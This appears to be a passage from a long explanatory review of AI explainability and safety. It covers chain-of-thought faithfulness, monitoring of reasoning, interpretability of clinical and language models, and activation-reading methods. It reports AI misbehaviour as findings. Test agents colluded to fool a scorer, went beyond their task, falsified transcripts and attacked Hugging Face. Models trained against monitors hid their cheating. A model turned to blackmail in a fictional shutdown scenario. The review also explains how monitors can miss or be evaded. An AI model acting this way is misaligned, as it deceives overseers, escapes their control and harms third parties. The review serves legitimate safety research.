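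Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7 per cent). The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These percentages therefore depend on the test conditions as well as the model.

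The method of counting matters too. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other language models. The two methods gave these rates:

| What the hint said | Single judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
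| The model had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the expert's opinion, probably because a model can mention the professor and then argue for the same option on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the judge may not. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the second method and seventh under the first. Young didn't have people label a sample of cases, so there is no human standard for judging which method is more accurate.

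By either method, the reasoning mentioned improper sources of an answer fairly often. This is encouraging for safety, but it doesn't invalidate the figure of less than 2 per cent, because Young didn't reward the models for using the hints. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, also suggest that the type of hint matters. They found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

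Reasoning models usually write their chain of thought separately from the answer they show the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in its answer in 0.5 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and in both in the remaining 32.3 per cent. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have found an acknowledgement in about a third of the cases, compared with almost nine-tenths for someone who read the reasoning.

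Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected answers in which a model had used a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own answers in a separate session, it marked a step as illogical in all 13 cases where a person had confirmed such an error. The paper takes results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. However, the model also marked steps as illogical in 40 of the other 56 questions, which makes finding all 13 less impressive.

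### Reading reasoning for signs of danger

A chain of thought can be useful for safety without being a complete explanation, because it can reveal misbehaviour even if it leaves out much of the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, recommend using a monitor, an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action or look into it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the text.

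They give two reasons to expect this to work. First, a sufficiently hard task forces a transformer to write out part of its reasoning, and the most severe harms, such as unnoticed sabotage, probably require planning of that kind. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a test. The second reason is weaker because later training could remove the habit.

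Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, a monitor may not detect dangerous behaviour. The text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network, and some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), earlier work by Emmons and colleagues showed that difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring sometimes failed even when the model needed its chain of thought to produce the behaviour. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour and fairly small models, of up to 31 billion parameters, so they don't show how often monitors would miss something dangerous in a leading model.

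Guan and colleagues (2025) published a set of tests that later researchers have adopted. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds. The first changes the model's input and checks whether a monitor can find evidence of the effect. The second checks whether a monitor can find a valid route to a correct answer, and the third whether it can detect behaviour such as cheating on an impossible programming task. Comparing monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything shows how much the reasoning helps.

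For tests that change the input, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the score

monitorability = min( P(flag | clue present, task passed) / R, 1 )

where *R* is the smallest share of passes that the planted clue must have caused. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks without a clue and 80 with one. The clue must then account for at least 40 of the 80 passes, so *R* is 0.5. If the monitor attributes 30 of the 80 passes to the clue, it flags 37.5 per cent of them, and the score is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. Dividing by *R* avoids penalising the monitor for passes that the clue didn't cause.

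The formula does not count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 1. False alarms matter a great deal when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 40 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,040 alarms, only 40 of them real. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful if the model can easily try again after an alarm. It would be much less useful if a person had to investigate each alarm.

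Measured monitorability also varies between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), however, found that a model that drafts and revises blocks of text, instead of writing strictly one token after another, was about as monitorable as the ordinary model it was compared with. This was despite its shorter chains of thought, which earlier research had found generally harder to monitor than longer ones.

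A developer could instead give the model a way to report its own misbehaviour as it happens. Golchin and Wetter (2026) tried this in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* and found that models reported only about 16 per cent of the cases that warranted it. The models never reported severe misbehaviour, even under more pressure to use the reporting tools. A developer therefore can't assume that a model whose reasoning reveals a problem will also report it.

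### How training can spoil the text

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not directly push the model to make its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues note that the reasoning can then contain things that developers penalise in answers, such as a plan to cheat.

It may seem sensible to penalise such plans too. Suppose a programming agent earns 1 point when its code passes a set of tests and loses 0.9 points when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Honest work passes 30 per cent of the time, and cheating always passes. The average rewards are then:

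| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 |
| Cheating with the plan written out | 0.1 |
| Cheating without mentioning it | 1.0 |

With the penalty, the agent earns more reward for honest work than for open cheating, but it earns the most for cheating silently. If the agent ever cheats silently during training, the reward will reinforce that behaviour, and the monitor will report fewer and fewer problems while the cheating continues. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites evidence of this from Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded the monitor.

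The pressure can also be indirect. The same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to write answers that please people may also change how it writes its reasoning. Human raters who see the reasoning may reward answers whose reasoning sounds good. Even if a developer uses the monitor only to find and fix flaws in the training tasks, several rounds of training may select for models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that developers may accidentally let the chain of thought affect the grading, and that rewards that don't match what the developer wants can also make reasoning harder to monitor.

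Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show chains of thought to users. Users could spot problems, but a company that publishes its models' reasoning has legal and reputational reasons to train the text to look safe, which would make it more plausible and probably less faithful. Korbak and colleagues don't want developers to rule out all training on reasoning, though, because some forms might make models behave better, and a developer might reasonably accept slightly worse monitoring in exchange.

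### What reasoning text revealed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, language models that can act through software tools, on cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' chains of thought and actions.

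Judging by their reasoning, the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the investigators' software assigned each agent one primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent.

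The reasoning also explains why the agents kept working for days after finding, within hours, an illegitimate way to produce the answers they needed. They had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so as METR understands it, the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. An investigator with only a list of actions would have had trouble working out that a false assumption caused so much of the activity.

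METR used the messages and reasoning together to trace how the incident developed. The main message board began on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible. Other agents joined and organised projects to deceive the scorer, and one of these grew into the attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked on 11 July, when over 90 per cent of the agents then established on the board took part. A large group of agents stopped abruptly early the next day, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

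METR also found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their actions were outside the task. One agent noted this, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Clearer instructions alone would not have stopped an agent that already recognised it was going beyond its task.

Part of this evidence depends on the agents having written frankly in their chains of thought, and METR isn't sure why they did. The agents worked hard to disguise their recorded actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If so, that policy preserved much of the evidence.

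The figures for motive are less certain than their precision suggests. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of the 100 agents carefully. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had falsified. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. Many transcripts had gaps, and OpenAI could redact the published report, although METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

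METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. In a handful of transcripts, an agent considered alerting a person to the misconduct, but none did. The agents wrote clearly about fooling the scorer, which is good evidence that they had that aim. The near-absence of statements about deceiving people is weaker evidence that they did not aim to do so, because models can leave out things that influence them.

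METR also couldn't test whether the stated motives had caused the attack. In the hint test, a researcher removes the hint and sees whether the answer changes. To do the same here, METR would have needed to tell the agents that nobody would check their transcripts, run them again, and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, and the investigators had no access to it.

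## Explaining a whole predictive model

Unlike METR's investigators, a hospital that owns a risk model can run it as often as it likes, on real or invented patients. A model explanation condenses the results of such runs, or the model's own formula, into something a person can read. Condensing loses detail, which matters for safety if the lost detail is about patients the model would harm.

### Routes to a model explanation

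People can read an interpretable model directly. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trained two such models on American mortgage applications from 2018. One is a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions that sorts applicants into eight groups, or leaves, each with its own probability of approval. The first question is about the applicant's debts relative to income. The other is an additive model, which has a curve for each feature, as the pneumonia model does. One curve drops abruptly where the loan reaches 80 per cent of the property's value, and again at 100 per cent.

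A person who reads every leaf or every curve sees the whole model. But many people start with a ranking of the features, which reduces each curve to one number and hides the two drops. Rankings can mislead even for a linear model, which has only one coefficient per feature. McDermid and colleagues point out that these coefficients are a crude guide to importance, and only if the features have similar scales. Recording body weight in grams instead of kilograms makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller without changing the predictions.

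Permutation importance works for any model, readable or not. A program shuffles one feature's values among the patients, so that each patient keeps her own record except for, say, somebody else's temperature. It then measures how much worse the model performs:

importance of feature *j* = score on the real data − score with feature *j* shuffled

This measure averages over all patients, so a feature that matters a great deal to a few of them can get a low score. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have asthma. Shuffling removes asthma from the records of about 475 of them and adds it to the records of about 475 other patients. If one in ten of these 950 changes turns a right decision into a wrong one, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, and asthma may rank near the bottom. The score also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, so it would not reveal that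 the pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk. If two blood tests carry the same information, both can look less important than they are, because the model still has one when the program shuffles the other.

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. It approximates the whole model, whereas LIME approximates it only near a single input. A small decision tree might reproduce a network's decisions for 98 per cent of 10,000 patients. The 200 mismatches could be scattered at random, or they could all fall among 250 patients on dialysis, in which case the tree would fail to match the network's decisions for 80 per cent of that group.

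An auditor can also explain thousands of single outputs and pool the explanations. The simplest way is to average the attributions, but opposite effects then cancel out. If a ventilator setting raises the scores of 500 patients by 4 points each and lowers the scores of another 500 by the same amount, its average attribution is zero. Averaging the absolute values gives 4, which shows that the setting matters but not that it works in both directions.

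The auditor can group patients with similar attributions instead of averaging across all of them. She would then find two groups of 500 and might notice that each came from a different hospital. Grouping keeps more detail than averaging, but a rare kind of case can still go unnoticed in a larger group. Any error in the attributions also carries over into the groups.

### Two networks for weaning patients off a ventilator

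Doctors in intensive care must decide when a patient can breathe without a mechanical ventilator. If they remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks on records of 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready in the next hour, and tested them on 231 others. One was a convolutional network, which scans its input for local patterns, and the other was a plain deep network.

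They then ranked 25 features with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's response to a patient with its response to a reference input. DeepLIFT's results are usually close to those of integrated gradients.

| | Convolutional network | Plain deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| Ready patient ranked above unready one | 94% | 93% |
| Importance of the patient's alertness | High | High |
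| Importance of ventilator mode and depth of breaths | Higher | Lower |
| Importance of age and gender | Near zero | Higher |

The networks perform almost equally well on both measures, but only the convolutional network's ranking of features fits clinical knowledge well. Jia and colleagues studied that network further, comparing its five most important features with the medical literature and consulting clinicians. The top feature was how sedated the patient is, and a published checklist for weaning also begins with whether the patient is cooperative and free of pain. The others were the oxygen level in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures, which reflect how hard the machine is working.

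A ranking that doctors recognise is some reason to prefer this network, but it could hide a problem. Doctors choose the ventilator's mode, and some modes make weaning difficult. If the training labels record when doctors actually removed the tube, the network may partly be detecting that a doctor has already started to wean the patient. It would then score well on old records but give little help to a doctor who has not yet decided.

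The convolutional network also gave ethnicity an importance near zero. McDermid and colleagues warn that it would be "over-simplistic" to conclude from such scores that this network is less biased than the other. Making a model ignore a protected characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias and can increase it. Other features can stand in for the missing one, as body weight partly does for gender. And if a sensor reads too high for patients with darker skin, a model that ignores ethnicity cannot correct for the error.

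How Jia and colleagues calculated the scores is another reason for caution. They averaged the attributions over the whole dataset, so ethnicity could score near zero if it raised the output for some patients and lowered it for others. They also used a reference input with the lowest recorded value of every feature. If the data code gender as 0 and 1, every patient coded 0 matches the reference and gets an attribution of zero for gender. A regulator can check for bias more directly by comparing error rates between ethnic groups.

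The readable models that Jia and colleagues tried were clearly worse on this task. The convolutional network ranked a ready patient above an unready one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for logistic regression and 81 per cent for a decision tree. This is some evidence, though not strong, against Rudin's view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. The comparison did not include an additive model with curves. Also, a random forest, which averages many trees, scored 75 per cent, below the single tree. This is unusual and may mean that the team tuned some models less carefully than others.

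### Where a model departs most from a trusted one

Wei and colleagues look for the worst case instead of an average. They compare the model *f* with a reference model *f₀* that experts already regard as safe. A program then searches an agreed set of inputs, the certification set *C*, for the input on which the two models differ most:

maximum deviation = max over *x* in *C* of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D measures the gap between two outputs, which in the experiments is the difference between two predicted probabilities. The reference model could be a risk score that doctors have used for decades, a decision tree that engineers have checked, or the approved version of a product that the manufacturer wants to update. The certification set should contain every input the model could encounter, however unlikely. For example, it should include a body temperature of 27°C, because a patient could be severely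 hypothermic.

The search is difficult because there are so many inputs. If a model has 46 features with ten possible values each, there are 10⁴⁶ combinations, far too many for a computer to try. But in an additive model, no curve depends on any other feature, so the program can find the highest point of each curve separately and add them up:

max Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) = Σ max fⱼ(xⱼ)

It then has to look up only 460 values. It does the same for the lowest points and keeps whichever result is further from the reference. This requires a model without terms for pairs of features, and Wei and colleagues left such terms out of theirs. The pneumonia model has terms for ten pairs, so its features could not all be handled separately.

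For example, an additive model might have a baseline score of −2.2 and three findings, while the reference model gives every patient a 10 per cent risk. If the additive model's curves peak at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, its highest possible score is 0, a risk of 50 per cent. If their lowest points are −0.8, −0.4 and −0.6, its lowest possible score is −4, a risk of 1.8 per cent. The maximum deviation from the reference model is therefore 40 percentage points, and the program also outputs the combination of findings that produces it.

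Decision trees are just as convenient, because all inputs in a leaf get the same output. To compare a tree of 20 leaves with a reference tree of 8, the program checks at most 160 pairs of leaves. A random forest is harder because its trees overlap in many ways, so the program reports the largest difference it has found so far and an upper limit on the difference for any input. In a test on income data, this limit fell as the forest grew, so a larger and less readable model does not necessarily behave more erratically.

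Neural networks such as the two for weaning are harder still. In 2022, tools could prove some facts about a network, but they examined one network at a time, and mostly only inputs very close to a given example. It might seem that a readable surrogate *s* could take the network's place. For suitable measures of distance,

max D(f, f₀) ≤ max D(f, s) + max D(s, f₀)

The last term is easy to calculate if *s* and *f₀* are both trees. But the term before it is the surrogate's largest error anywhere in the certification set. Matching the network for 98 per cent of patients does not limit that error, and Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees a limit on it.

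In the mortgage example, the additive model's estimates exceeded the reference tree's by the most for applicants with a debt-to-income ratio above 52 per cent. The tree gave them a low probability of approval, while the additive model gave them a much higher one because they had requested preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's estimate. The additive model's estimates fell furthest below the tree's in a leaf where the tree gave everyone a probability of 65 per cent. The additive model gave much lower probabilities to applicants in that leaf with low incomes and large loans, and an expert might decide that the tree was too crude.

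The method also found a possible fault in an additive model that predicts who has a high income. The model's curve for investment losses dips strangely between $1,598 and $1,759. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip may be an accident of the data. A person reading the curve could have spotted it, but the program found it without anyone deciding to inspect that feature.

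An exact result guarantees that the two models never differ by more than the stated amount within the certification set, but not that either model is safe. If the reference model had learned from the same hospital records as the pneumonia model, both could underestimate the risk for asthmatic patients and still differ very little. Using a scoring rule written by doctors who regard asthma as dangerous as the reference model would have exposed the problem. Wei and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer could choose a reference model that hides the new model's faults.

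A large deviation is a reason to investigate, but it may come from an input that cannot occur. In the income data, one feature records gender and another records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a search that sets each feature separately can produce a man who is recorded as a wife. Setting features separately makes the search fast, but it also tends to exaggerate the deviation because it allows these impossible inputs.

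### Looking for unknown shortcuts in images

Curves are of little use for an image model, whose inputs are single pixels, so researchers usually use saliency maps of many images instead. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* for networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several teams had reported excellent results, but they had taken images of infected and uninfected people from different collections. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart.

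DeGrave and colleagues built similar networks, which performed well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between collections.

As a further check, the team trained another kind of network to make X-rays of uninfected people look infected, and vice versa. The network changed the brightness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed the letters.

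The team then edited images to test these suspicions. Replacing the letters on an uninfected person's X-ray with those from an infected person's raised the score by 13.85 log-odds, multiplying the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 collection, also raised the predicted odds.

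This is good evidence that explanations can identify particular shortcuts, though the team had strong reason to suspect some existed. An earlier study had also found that networks could use text on X-rays to detect pneumonia. The maps narrowed the search, and the edited images confirmed the result.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied the harder case, in which the person using the explanation does not know what to look for. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one category. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched its answer to that category more than 85 per cent of the time. Normal networks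 switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

The table shows results for the tag in the hand X-rays, from which the networks estimated a child's stage of growth. A score near 0 means two images have nothing in common, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, and scores above 0.75 mean high similarity. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
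|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps of an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty network relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the normal network ignored it. An engineer who trusted them would therefore often raise a false alarm. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag best, but it also had the highest score for the network that did not use the tag. This fits the earlier finding that the method traces outlines regardless of what the network has learned. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background.

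Adebayo and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. The evidence is less clear-cut than that, because on their own scale three of the methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and normal networks, and that difference could be a sign of the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this and concludes, more hopefully, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. But an engineer usually has only one network and no normal version to compare it with. If she looks only at images without the tag, no map can highlight it.

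The team also tested two other kinds of explanation. In the first, the user names a concept and supplies examples of it, and the method measures how strongly the network's answer depends on that concept. This method detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but only when someone had thought to test for them, and it struggled with the blur even then. The second method ranks training images by how much they influenced an answer. It also relies on the user, who has to start from an image that contains the shortcut.

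Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had heard about possible shortcuts beforehand. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
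| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had the concept method and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who had SmoothGrad or concepts still rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated both the same. A rating of 3 is unlikely to stop a release by itself, but it might lead a careful team to run more tests. Influential images made people equally doubtful about both models, so they didn't help people tell the models apart.

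### What testing on new data finds

A test on new data can reveal a fault without anyone guessing what it is. Suppose a hospital uses Adebayo and colleagues' faulty network and puts the same tag on every hand X-ray. Of the children the network would otherwise have put in other categories, it would move more than 85 per cent to the category it associates with the tag. Staff who compared its answers with the correct ones would quickly notice the errors, even if they had never thought about the tag.

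Testing can also find a problem that explanations conceal. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that heatmaps highlighted the areas that radiologists consider important, but their experiments showed that the database biased the network's results. A heatmap can highlight the lungs whether the network is detecting disease there or only a difference in how two hospitals process their images.

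In DeGrave and colleagues' study, testing at other hospitals revealed the loss of performance, and the explanations helped find the cause. A developer who knows about the letters can cover them up and collect images of infected and uninfected people in the same way. If the developer knew only that performance had halved, they might just add more images from the same collections.

Testing on new data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there, however. The networks in that study also relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between infected and uninfected people in both datasets. Patients' sex could cause a similar problem, because a network can recognise it from an X-ray at almost any hospital. If more men than women are infected everywhere, using sex will improve the network's results everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts probably also produced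 some of the performance that the networks retained at new hospitals, and that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of total performance. An auditor who tested the networks only at other hospitals would have overestimated how much they had learned about COVID-19.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one image property, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate infected from uninfected patients in a dataset, a diagnostic model could use the same property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It doesn't require explaining a model, but it finds only the kinds of shortcut for which somebody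 has built a classifier.

In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large collection of X-rays and picks out images for a person to check. The paper notes that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts, and recommends thorough checks before developing a model. Such checks could have caught the mismatched letters but not the asthma problem, which did not come from errors in the records.

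## Explaining a language model through its internal activations

The pneumonia model takes 46 findings as inputs, and each measures the same thing for every patient. A language model takes text of almost any length, and the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so nobody can draw a curve for the twelfth word of a prompt. Permutation importance would require shuffling the twelfth words of a thousand prompts, which mostly produces nonsense. The output is also text, and the same model may translate a letter, write a program and advise a patient, so there is no single score to explain. Trying every input to find the worst one is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of only 20 tokens.

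Many researchers therefore study what the network computes between receiving text and producing it. At the position of each token, a transformer keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which each layer uses and updates. In the first layer, the list represents little more than the token itself. After the last layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token that could come next. In the layers between, activations also represent what the network has inferred so far, for example that the user is probably a child. This inference may never appear in the chain of thought, and a person can't read it from the raw numbers. Researchers call methods that use activations white-box, and methods that only exchange text with the model black-box.

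### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in an activation. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, records the activation *h* that each produces at a chosen layer, and finds weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the others. The weights pick out a direction, and *p* rises as an activation moves along it.

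Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2025 on a small Google model, with 4,046 training prompts. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous question. The probes were almost perfect even on these prompts. They also need so little compute that a developer could use them to monitor a model in use.

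A successful probe shows that the activation contains some information that separates the two groups, but that information may be about something other than harm. In the original data, the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a probe could have detected that until the team removed the difference. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. To test this, a researcher can add the probe's direction to the activation (called steering) or remove it while the model is running, and see whether the output changes as predicted. The test needs a comparison with a random direction of the same size, because any large enough change to the activation can affect what the model writes.

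### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property that somebody labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the properties without labels. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from them:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

In the standard version, training minimises

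‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt activation ĥ matches the original. The second charges for every active feature, so most features stay at zero for any given token. (The columns of W₂ have a fixed length. Otherwise the program could avoid the charge by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns.)

The choice of λ affects which features training finds. Suppose one description of an activation has feature values that add up to 10 and leaves an error of 1, while a sparser description has values that add up to 5 and leaves an error of 3. Training minimises the error plus λ times the sum of the feature values. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2 and 3.5, so training favours the detailed description. With λ = 0.5, they are 6 and 5.5, so it favours the sparser one. Researchers have no list of the model's true features to check either description against.

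The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it, for example "AI regulation". The label is a guess, which the researcher can test by setting the feature's activation to zero or raising it and seeing how the model's output changes.

Smith and colleagues used their harmful-request task to test whether SAEs were worth the effort. A probe that could read only one SAE feature failed to fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on the new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when given the rebuilt activation ĥ, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had missed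 the model's concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept of it.

The SAE did quickly reveal the differences in formatting. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for shortcuts and poor data. After these and other disappointing results, the Google DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour when nobody yet knows what to look for.

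### Circuits

Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps that led to an output, because a list of active features doesn't show which of them led to it. In one version, a program builds an attribution graph. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each SAE feature affected a particular output, then draws the most important connections.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user asked the model to work out a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the question. Both the model's own result and the tool's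 influenced the answer it wrote, but its own had more influence.

This decision explanation is more informative than a list of influential words. It suggests that the model relied on a sum it had already done, which does not require a plan to deceive anyone. The graph is an estimate that depends on how good the SAE features are. A direct test would be to suppress the features for 91 and see whether the model then reports 492.

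### Translating activations into words

Other methods turn an activation directly into language without using a dictionary of features. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It often produces gibberish when applied to early layers, because those layers encode information differently from the last layer.

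Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activation would change the final-layer activations at the same position and all later ones, and they average the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

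Multiplying a new activation by this matrix, and then by the model's final matrix *W*, gives a score for every token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. The lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

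Gurnee and colleagues tested it by intervening on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a fictional scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While the model was still reading, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the activations. With these removed, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

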